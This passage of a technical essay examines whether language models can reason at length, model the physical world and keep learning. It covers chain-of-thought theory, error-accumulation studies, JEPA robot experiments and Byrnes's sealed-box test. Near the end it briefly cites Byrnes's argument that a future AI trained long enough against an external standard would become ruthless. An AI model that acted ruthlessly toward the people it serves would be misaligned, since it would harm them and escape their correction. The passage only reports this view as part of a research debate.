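*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of this depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input.

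| Steps written for n input tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the swaps, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

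The second row includes a later improvement on a result by Merrill and Sabharwal. They showed that with logarithmically many chain-of-thought steps, a model can solve only problems solvable with logarithmic memory, a class that contains TC⁰ and may be larger. Work surveyed by Kolaitis and Sengupta lowers this limit to TC⁰, so a very short chain of thought adds little or nothing in theory.

The last row is the most striking, because polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for what a computer can do in a reasonable amount of time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine. To identify the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its position, finds the last step when the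 head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. A million passes through a large model would also take a great deal of computation, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

More chain-of-thought steps let a model solve more problems, however many steps it already has. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of at least n steps, raising the budget to a slightly higher power makes new problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with n. Unlike the claim about swaps, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The limit isn't specific to transformers, since ordinary computers can also solve more problems when they have more running time.

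### What training finds

All these results concern whether suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about this in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They asked which problems a transformer can learn from short chains of thought and then solve with longer ones. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the answer was again only problems in TC⁰. Under these conditions, the extra power that chain of thought adds in theory doesn't carry over to longer problems.

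The imitation of a Turing machine relies on copying long strings and finding the most recent entry about a given cell of the tape, and transformers don't reliably learn to do either at lengths beyond those in training. Kraus and colleagues found a way around both problems. They give each cell its own "signpost" token, so that the model can match names instead of counting positions. They also have the model log changes, such as "from 3 to 5", instead of bare values. The model finds the current value by comparing how often the cell changed to each value with how often it changed from it, so the order of the entries no longer matters.

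With these devices, and a vocabulary that can grow with the problem, a transformer can provably learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. The proofs assume an idealised learner, so how closely they describe gradient descent is an open question, but experiments also suggest that the devices help. Small transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and permutations failed on longer examples, and did better with signposts and change logs. Similar formatting in prompts also helped existing open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The failures look like an engineering problem with known remedies, but they also show that a proof of what transformers can express is poor evidence of what a trained one will do.

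### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of language models, has made a simpler argument against generating text one token at a time. He assumes that each token has a probability e of introducing an error from which the model can never recover. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.37, and a 10,000-token answer with probability 0.00005.

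The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the model can't recover from errors. If it corrects 99% of them, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001 per token, and a 10,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.90. But at a million tokens the probability is back to 0.00005. Correcting 99% of errors makes answers 100 times as long feasible, but for even longer answers the model needs to make fewer errors or catch more of them.

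Models that run code and read the error messages recover from many mistakes. The longest tasks in METR's measurements take a skilled person many hours and surely require far more than 10,000 tokens, so a model that completes half of them must make fatal errors much less often than once per thousand tokens.

The assumption of independent errors also fails. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models on about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ fitted the results badly. They suggest that most errors occur because the model gives slight attention to irrelevant tokens. Because the same imperfect weights process every token, the resulting small deviations tend to be in the same direction, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold.

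Their own formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that roughly counts the ways of going wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Real models therefore stay reliable for longer than LeCun's formula predicts and then deteriorate more abruptly, though at extreme lengths the new formula falls more slowly than an exponential.

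The formula fitted nearly all the tasks. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again. Prompts could also reduce the noise. Labelling each digit with its place value made the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash better at multiplication than Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt.

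Yuan and colleagues offer a more theoretical version of the compounding argument. If each of k steps can magnify an existing error by a factor L greater than 1, the total error can be as large as Lᵏ times the initial one. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that errors actually grow that fast. As evidence of an intrinsic difficulty, they cite GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 29.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark that GPT-6 Astra has since almost completely solved. LeCun was right that long unaided answers are fragile, but his formula is a poor guide to how fragile they are and is of little use for systems that check their work.

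### Outside the training distribution

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise well to examples like those they trained on but unreliably to others. The claim is hard to test on a large language model because the training text is too vast to search for everything similar to a question. So a correct answer may come from a near-copy in the training data, and a wrong one may be an occasional error rather than a failure to generalise.

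*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) avoided the problem by building a tiny world in which relying on similarity gives the wrong answer. The world is a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the correct outcome of one of them throughout training.

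Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose outcome is 0. The patterns that differ from it in one cell are 010, 100 and 111, and all three have the outcome 1. Whichever pattern is hidden, these neighbors have the opposite outcome, because changing one cell changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Gray proved that several standard methods of prediction by similarity must therefore predict the wrong outcome for the hidden pattern.

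A two-layer transformer could nevertheless infer the hidden pattern. Gray trained the model to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next. A wrong guess about the pattern caused errors one step later in cells where the model did receive feedback, and training gradually removed those errors by correcting the guess. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded with short training, while 47 of 60 did with longer training on the patterns that had failed at first. In a related world with a wider neighbourhood, all 10 runs succeeded with multi-step training and none did when the model predicted only one step.

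Gray also used ordinary next-token prediction to train a slightly different transformer on chains of two operations such as XOR and OR. It did better than the similarity-based methods on pairs of operations that it had never seen combined. Gray claims only that this rules out the strongest version of the interpolation argument, that transformers can't discover unseen rules even in principle. He leaves open when large language models do anything similar.

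That is a fair statement of the result, but I would not take the case against Marcus much further. The training data determined the missing answer, since two consecutive steps contain enough information to solve for it. The model therefore inferred a hidden fact about a familiar world and did not have to cope with an unfamiliar one. Gray accepts that transformers often fail on sequences longer than those in training, which is closer to what Marcus has in mind. There is now a counterexample to Marcus's argument as a claim about what networks can't do, but plenty of evidence supports it as a warning about reliability, including the results of Kraus and colleagues.

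### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most widely discussed test of these limits is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles whose difficulty can be raised without changing the underlying logic. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of pieces, River Crossing requires ferrying pairs of people under restrictions on who may be together, and Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks. The tested models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without extended reasoning. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, and software checked every move.

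On easy puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on moderately difficult ones, and on the hardest puzzles every model scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning skills that generalise, and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

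Critics replied that the tests measured more than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that an evaluation must distinguish "reasoning from typing". The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. At ten tokens a move, 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the output limit. But the failures began at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves and perhaps 2,600 tokens, so the limit can explain only the failures on the largest puzzles.

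The objection about River Crossing is stronger. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle with N pairs of people and a boat that holds k has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three in the larger puzzles, so those with more than five pairs were impossible, and models should not be marked down for failing them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of this puzzle are rare on the web, which fits Marcus's argument.

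Error accumulation better explains the Hanoi results. Raju and Netrapalli repeated the puzzle with ten disks, shuffled the labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy collapsed in much the same way, and the curve followed their noise formula. If the models mostly know how to solve the puzzle but lose their place while carrying out the solution, it makes sense that supplying the algorithm didn't help.

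Losing one's place is still a limitation, and it would matter in a system that had to do long, exact procedures unaided. Random errors don't obviously explain all the failures, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, although a model simply following the rule should be about equally accurate at the same move in both puzzles. The experiment showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at this kind of work, but it did not establish a barrier for transformers in general. The models also had no way to run code during the test, which is how one would normally solve a Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks.

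### Does a model with tools count as neurosymbolic?

Marcus and others propose neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with symbolic methods. The network guides what to try, and the symbolic methods add precision. Most respondents to the AAAI survey's questions on reasoning considered symbolic methods of this kind necessary.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, a neural network proposes steps of a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language, while a search procedure explores the alternatives. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and the network then trains on the successful proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated the problems into formal language.

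A language model with a code interpreter and access to Lean has the same basic ingredients. It can write a short program to track a million swaps or solve the Tower of Hanoi, and the interpreter will execute it exactly. The TC⁰ bound and the noise in attention then matter only for writing the program. Raju and Netrapalli regard their own test problems as useful for studying errors but of no direct practical interest, since models can easily write code to solve them. RLVR also brings symbolic checkers into training, much as AlphaProof does.

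I think the leading laboratories have built neurosymbolic systems in the ordinary meaning of the term, though they don't emphasize the name. Someone with a stricter definition could object that AlphaProof can't output a proof unless the checker accepts it, whereas a chatbot may answer from its weights without using its tools. Developers can remove that difference by requiring a check wherever one exists. Tools don't satisfy a more demanding version of the proposal, which requires explicit symbols and rules inside the system's own representation of the world, where they would govern everyday reasoning as well as mathematics.

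Exact tools can also miss errors the model makes when it translates a question into formal terms. An interpreter will run a program that solves the wrong problem, and Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Most questions outside mathematics and programming have no formal statement to check.

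## Can a system trained mainly on text understand the physical world?

Lean can't check whether a stack of plates will topple when someone pulls out the second one, because the question has no formal statement. People answer it easily, usually from experience with plates rather than from reading. Yann LeCun thinks language models fall short on this kind of knowledge. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build an alternative. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that his Paris company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in seed funding. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the project starts with fundamental research and will not have a product within months.

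### LeCun's argument

The argument has kept much the same structure since 2022, and one can accept some of its premises without the others:

1. Text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting.
2. Predicting raw video is a poor way to fill the gap, because a model that must predict every pixel spends capacity on details nobody could predict.
3. Coping with new situations takes planning, and planning needs a model of what each action would cause.

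LeCun concludes that human-level AI needs systems that learn from sensory data, predict abstract representations of it, and choose actions by search.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argued that much common sense appears in no text and comes from contact with the physical world. Infants learn within months, mostly by watching, that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported objects fall. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compared the amount of data a large language model trains on with the amount a child receives through vision. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 1 byte per second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

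This comparison is weaker than it looks. The two totals are nearly equal, and bytes are a poor measure of information when each moment of vision is almost identical to the last. Children blind from birth also acquire common sense. V-JEPA 2, a video model LeCun helped build at Meta, does not come near a child's competence, even though it trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. The premise is more convincing as a claim about the kind of information in text, since people seldom write down how firmly to grip a wet glass. It also applies to fewer systems than it used to, because the leading models now train on images and other media as well as text.

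The objection to predicting video starts from the fact that there are too many possible frames to list, whereas a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Even a small colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 separate values. If a car approaching a fork could go either way, a model trained to minimise its average pixel error does best by predicting a blur of both outcomes. It also has to predict details such as leaves, ripples and carpet texture, which have no bearing on where the car goes.

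Video generators now largely avoid the blur by sampling one plausible future instead of averaging them all. LeCun still claims in his slides that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video. That claim is too strong, but the argument that such prediction is wasteful remains.

On planning, LeCun contrasts agents that map a situation directly to an action with agents that predict outcomes and search among them. He puts language-model agents in the first group, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This description fits the models of 2022 better than it fits reasoning models, which write out alternatives, reject some of them and run code to see what happens. But a written plan is only as good as the model's knowledge of what each step would cause, so for physical tasks the dispute still depends on what a model can learn from text.

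### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture, learns by filling gaps in its input with abstract vectors. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this to video. One training step goes as follows:

1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 × 16 pixels in area, and hides some of them.
2. A context encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
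3. A target encoder turns the complete clip into vectors.
4. A predictor receives the context vectors, along with markers for the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the target encoder's vectors at those positions.
5. The training software adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted and target vectors.

In symbols, the loss is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

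where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, E and Ē are the context and target encoders, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and "sg" means that training does not adjust what is inside the brackets.

Because the loss compares vectors instead of pixels, the encoders can leave out details the predictor could never get right, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep the path of a moving object. But both encoders could also leave out everything and give the same vector for every clip, a failure researchers call collapse. The predictor would then match that vector perfectly and the loss would be zero, although the network had learned nothing.

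V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse partly by making the target encoder's weights a running average of the context encoder's past weights, so that the targets change slowly. The "sg" operation also stops training from directly adjusting the targets to make them easier to predict. Collapse is still mathematically possible, since producing the same vector for every input would give zero loss, but in practice the model learns more useful representations.

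Another way is to penalise collapse in the loss itself. A method called VICReg adds a penalty when any component of the vectors varies too little across a batch of examples, and another when different components duplicate each other. The newer SIGReg projects the vectors onto many random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) gives the loss of LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg, as

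‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(S)

where sₜ₊₁ is the encoded next state, ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction of it, S is the batch of encoded states and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every state had the same vector, the prediction error would vanish, but the penalty would be large, because one repeated value looks nothing like a bell curve. *LeWorldModel* (2026) contrasts this simple formula with that of PLDM, an earlier model whose seven-term objective made training unstable and hard to tune.

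Preventing collapse ensures that the vectors carry information, but not necessarily what a task needs. LeCun acknowledged in 2022 that the design of the encoders and predictor implicitly determines what gets left out. His proposal also included an extra variable to represent choices such as left or right at a fork. The formula for V-JEPA 2 has no such variable, so when the future could go either way, the predictor must output one compromise vector, a milder version of the blur that LeCun objects to in video prediction.

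### Planning by search

Ordinary video shows what tends to happen, but not what a robot's own movements would cause. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the trained encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. Each movement is recorded as seven numbers for changes in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. The training used no rewards and no labels for the task or whether an attempt succeeded. The researchers call the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned".

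To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software encodes the photograph as z_g and the current camera image as z, and looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the current state of the robot's hand. It samples random candidates (800 per round in the robot tests), predicts where each would lead, and draws the next round from around those that end nearest the goal. After ten rounds the arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

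Assran and colleagues compared this system with Octo, which imitates recorded robot demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to plan in the same way. None of the systems had been trained on data from the two laboratories where they were tested.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
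| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, so small differences in the results mean little. The arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. This may be because the longer task came with two extra photographs, one of the object in the robot's grip and one of it near its destination, and the software switched between goals on a fixed schedule. People had therefore done much of the planning in advance. In the comparison with Cosmos, the search looked only one action ahead.

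Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action despite considering a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC. Its poor results may therefore be due more to the computation its predictions require than to their quality, but that computation is a large part of LeCun's complaint. V-JEPA 2-AC had a different weakness. It was sensitive to camera position because it has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

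LeCun's full proposal is much more ambitious. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, including one that configures the others for each task. The cost function that the system minimises would include guardrails meant to keep it safe, and planning would happen at several levels. A plan for a trip from New York to Paris would start with "get to the airport", which a lower level would turn into "find a taxi", and so on down to muscle movements. V-JEPA 2-AC plans only at the lowest of these levels.

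### The JEPA results of 2026

Newer JEPAs have improved on Meta's. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of patches. It succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm tests, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. On tasks that involved placing an object, Slot-JEPA scored 76.7% and V-JEPA 2.1 scored zero. A better predictor accounts for part of the gain, since replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its overall score to 58.3%.

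*Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds tactile information and successfully grasped and lifted the object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for V-JEPA 2.1. In one failure, V-JEPA 2.1 squeezed too hard and still didn't lift the object high enough. LeCun's objection to text thus also applies to video, because a camera records contact forces only indirectly.

Long tasks remain difficult. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to predict the next state and propose actions, so that the search starts from sensible candidates. Success on tasks with a lot of physical contact rose from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%. With the goal 100 steps away, success reached only 46.2%, up from 10.9%. On a real robot arm, *Traj-LeWM* (2026) reached 14 of 20 goals and LeWorldModel reached 10, although each goal was only 1.5 seconds ahead in a recorded movement. The paper calls this result preliminary.

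All these comparisons are with other JEPAs. The more important comparison is with vision-language-action models, which start from a network pretrained on images and text and learn to output robot movements. If training on text provided nothing useful about the physical world, these models should be at a clear disadvantage. The best known is π0.5, developed by Physical Intelligence.

*La-JEPA* (2026) performed about as well as π0.5 on average over four real-robot tasks. That is impressive because the part of La-JEPA that chooses actions had trained only on demonstrations of those tasks, while π0.5 also had extensive earlier training on robot data. La-JEPA was the best model at pushing a T-shaped block into place. π0.5, which has a language background, was the best at the longest task, setting out two plates, a spoon and a fork. Of the four tasks, that is the closest to clearing the dinner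 table, LeCun's stock example of what AI can't do.

Other comparisons are just as uneven. In tests for *RoboJEPA* (2026), which plans from a single photograph of the final goal, π0.5 succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place attempts but never lifted an object in a separate task. RoboJEPA succeeded at least sometimes on every task, and did better as the model grew. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) reached 81.0% on tasks from its pretraining, 6.5 points above Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, but it watched a video of a person doing the task while GR00T received only a caption. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) beat GR00T 86% to 13% at putting a can in a drawer, but lost 44% to 58% at moving an object from a placemat to a bowl.

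La-JEPA, JEPA-ICL and V-JEPA Policy learn from demonstrations to output actions, with prediction in representation space as an aid. They also don't depend on the kind of search that LeCun recommends, so their success supports his view of what a model should predict more than his view of how it should act. The same kind of prediction can also help a language-based model. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that adding V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model raised its success by 7.4% on the LIBERO robot benchmark, and that on a real robot the combined model beat the original with a fifth of the demonstrations.

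### Generating the world instead

People use "world model" to mean several different things. LeCun means something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as quoted in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs also works on world models, describes them as models that learn the structure of space and time, including how light falls on a surface. Her definition includes video generators, which LeCun explicitly excludes in his slides.

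Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text prompt and lets a user move through it in real time. Each new frame depends on the user's actions, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Minecraft. With no practice in the real game, the agent learned to find diamonds, which can take over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

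A model that has to reproduce what the camera sees can't succeed by giving the same output for every input, and people can check its output for errors such as a cup passing through a table. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) proposes a generative design of this kind, with a language model as its backbone. Computing demands are less of an obstacle than Cosmos's four-minute planning times suggest, because Dreamer 4 runs in real time on one graphics processor. It does so by predicting compressed vectors, from which a separate network can redraw the picture. The generative approach is therefore closer to LeCun's than his slides imply. Both use models that predict vectors, but they differ over whether the vectors must contain enough detail to redraw the scene.

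Both camps still use transformers. The encoders and predictors in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, as is the world model in Dreamer 4. DeepMind has published little about the network inside Genie 3, but the original Genie also used transformers. LeCun's proposal would be a paradigm shift because it changes the training objective and what the system learns from, and it could succeed without replacing attention.

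A language model and a world model can also work together. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language model acts as the agent, and a world model generates camera views of the results its actions would have. After brief training on ten failed attempts by a real robot, the world model generated plausible views of the robot successfully placing a can, including a purple can that was not in that training data.

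### What prediction can teach

Some critics hold that text prediction can't produce a model of the world. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of words, and argue that more scale improves fluency without adding any contact with reality. But this describes a language model's output, not how the network calculates the probability of each word. If the best way to predict the next word is to keep track of the situation the text describes, training could well produce a network that does so.

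The classic evidence that a model can learn about a world from a written record of it is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained small classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors, and the best ones were wrong less than 2% of the time. When they edited the vectors to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using this information. However, a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while a written description of a physical scene, such as a kitchen, omits most of its details.

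*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can do very well on ordinary journeys even when its implied map is badly wrong. Transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York produced valid routes nearly every time. But the street map implied by those routes contained roads that don't exist, some of them passing over others. Detours at a rate of 1% cut one model's accuracy from almost 100% to about two thirds. These were small models trained only on directions, so the result is weak evidence of what a leading language model knows about Manhattan.

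The Othello experiment tested whether a network contains a model of its world, and the detours tested whether such a model still works after something unexpected happens. A robot needs a model that does, because its gripper will sometimes slip. The multimodal models of 2025 were still weak by this standard. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model and got the best results among models of about 8 billion parameters, including 84.0% on a general test of video understanding. But it scored only 44.5% on MVP, which gives credit only when a model answers correctly about both of two nearly identical videos. Random guessing scores 25% and people score about 93%. Much larger models may do better, but *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, also finds that such models get some physics right and then reason about it inconsistently.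 JEPAs have not met the standard either, because V-JEPA 2-AC depended heavily on the position of the camera.

Training that includes departures from the usual path seems to help. The taxi models trained on random routes coped with detours much better than those trained on efficient ones. In real-robot trials for *VLA-JEPA* (2026), π0.5 did not try again after a failed grasp, because its training demonstrations never showed a second attempt. The paper credits VLA-JEPA's ability to regrasp to pretraining on videos of people, who often miss and try again. The advantage was limited, since both models picked up a banana in only about half of ten trials. Still, ordinary human video supplied examples of retrying that the curated robot demonstrations lacked, and a language-based model could train on the same video.

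## Can language models keep learning and go beyond human knowledge?

A robot can learn to retry a failed grasp by training on human video, but its weights usually stay fixed after training, as do a language model's. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. The academic field of continual learning helps less than its name suggests because, according to *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), it has mainly studied classifiers that learn new categories without losing old ones.

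Some critics see the inability to keep learning as the clearest reason to expect a paradigm shift. A model with this limit might still do a great deal of existing work, but it would have more trouble inventing a new field of science, where each discovery has to become familiar before anyone can build on it.

### Context, notes and weights

A language model working for a week on an unfamiliar codebase learns within each session from whatever is in its context window. If a command fails, for example, it will probably try another. This in-context learning is fast and changes no weights, but it ends with the session. To keep what it learned, the model can write notes to a file, which software loads into the context window next time. The notes last, but the model has to interpret them again each time it reads them.

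Developers can also train the model on a record of the week. What it learns then shapes every later computation without taking up any context. But training takes more computation than writing a note, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. A person or program also has to decide which parts of the record to train on, because it will contain mistakes as well as discoveries.

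### The sealed box

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, proposed a demanding test of this in the discussion below his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026). He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. The models pass if they make the kind of progress that people made between 30,000 BC and today. People did this with the same type of brain throughout and no textbooks from outside. Byrnes thinks current language models would fail, however long they had.

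*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) sets out his reasoning more fully, starting with a simpler case. A deep Q network is a reinforcement learning agent that learns to play Atari games by changing its weights based on the results of its moves. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move of one such agent as it improves over a million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may play as well as the agent did at the end of those steps. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the agent would. The agent improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activations.

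An ideal imitator that could search over every possible computer program would eventually find and run the learning algorithm of the agent it was imitating. A transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can compute. Byrnes therefore expects a language model to be good at imitating "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but bad at imitating the process that takes Joe from one to the other. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory and the common beginner's mistakes, but not a general method for making sense of a subject that nobody has invented yet.

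He thinks long context windows don't solve the problem. He proposes removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would be unable to answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires some understanding of matrix multiplication, which requires some understanding of matrices, and a single pass through the network has a limited number of layers for building one idea on another. The weights don't change between passes, so the textbook is as unfamiliar on the next pass as it was on the first. The model's own notes don't help because they only add more unfamiliar text to the context window.

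Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. He thinks people would fail a similar test. If a series of capable adults from before linear algebra was invented each had one hour to develop it and could only leave notes for the next person, he expects they would never make progress, because becoming comfortable with the concepts takes longer than an hour.

### How a language model might pass

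Several people who replied to Byrnes think he underestimates written reasoning. Information can't flow from a late layer back to an early one within a pass, but the model can write its conclusion down, and the first layer can read it on the next pass. A model that has worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to itself and look it up whenever it needed the concept. Reinforcement learning could reward useful explanations. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time computation supports this in principle.

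Byrnes replies that a system can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding what it is computing. That is true, but his argument about unfamiliar textbooks goes too far if it means that a definition in the context window can never help with the next step. Models use newly defined terms all the time. It is still unclear how many new concepts they can build on one another before they stop using them correctly, and the linear algebra experiment would be a good way to find out.

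There is little direct evidence on whether a transformer can learn to imitate learning. In algorithm distillation, researchers train a transformer on the histories of agents improving at a task, then test whether it improves on a new task with its weights frozen. Byrnes objects that the transformer may only have learned the agent's best strategy and started using it sooner. He suggests cutting off the training data while the agent is still improving, to see whether the transformer goes on to overtake it. In the discussion, a commenter offered a published learning curve as proof that a transformer had done this, but withdrew the claim after it emerged that the transformer had probably seen much more of the agent's progress than the chart showed.

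Updating the weights is a more promising route, and Byrnes's argument against imitation doesn't rule it out. If software collects a model's experience and trains the model on it, that software is doing the learning. One commenter points to Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model. A slower version already happens when each generation of models trains partly on what people have learned from the last one. Human knowledge also accumulates by teaching each new generation, so it may not matter much if no individual model learns for a thousand years.

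Language models learning in a sealed box need a way to decide which ideas to keep. If they train on whatever they judge correct, Byrnes expects small errors to enter the weights, produce further errors and eventually ruin the project. Some external standard has to separate good ideas from bad ones. The core of his safety argument is that a system that learned from such a standard for long enough would become ruthless. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can provide the standard. Byrnes points out that people made mathematical progress for centuries without a proof checker, but this shows only that learning with one would differ from the human method, and it might still work. His concern is stronger in subjects where no program can check whether an idea is right.

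Byrnes's closed-box test is also much harder than any test AI developers have to pass, because they can run experiments, ask experts and retrain their models every few months. A recipe that fails his test could still produce a great deal of new science if people chose the training data, although it would then depend on those people for the step that he considers essential.

### The "Era of Experience"

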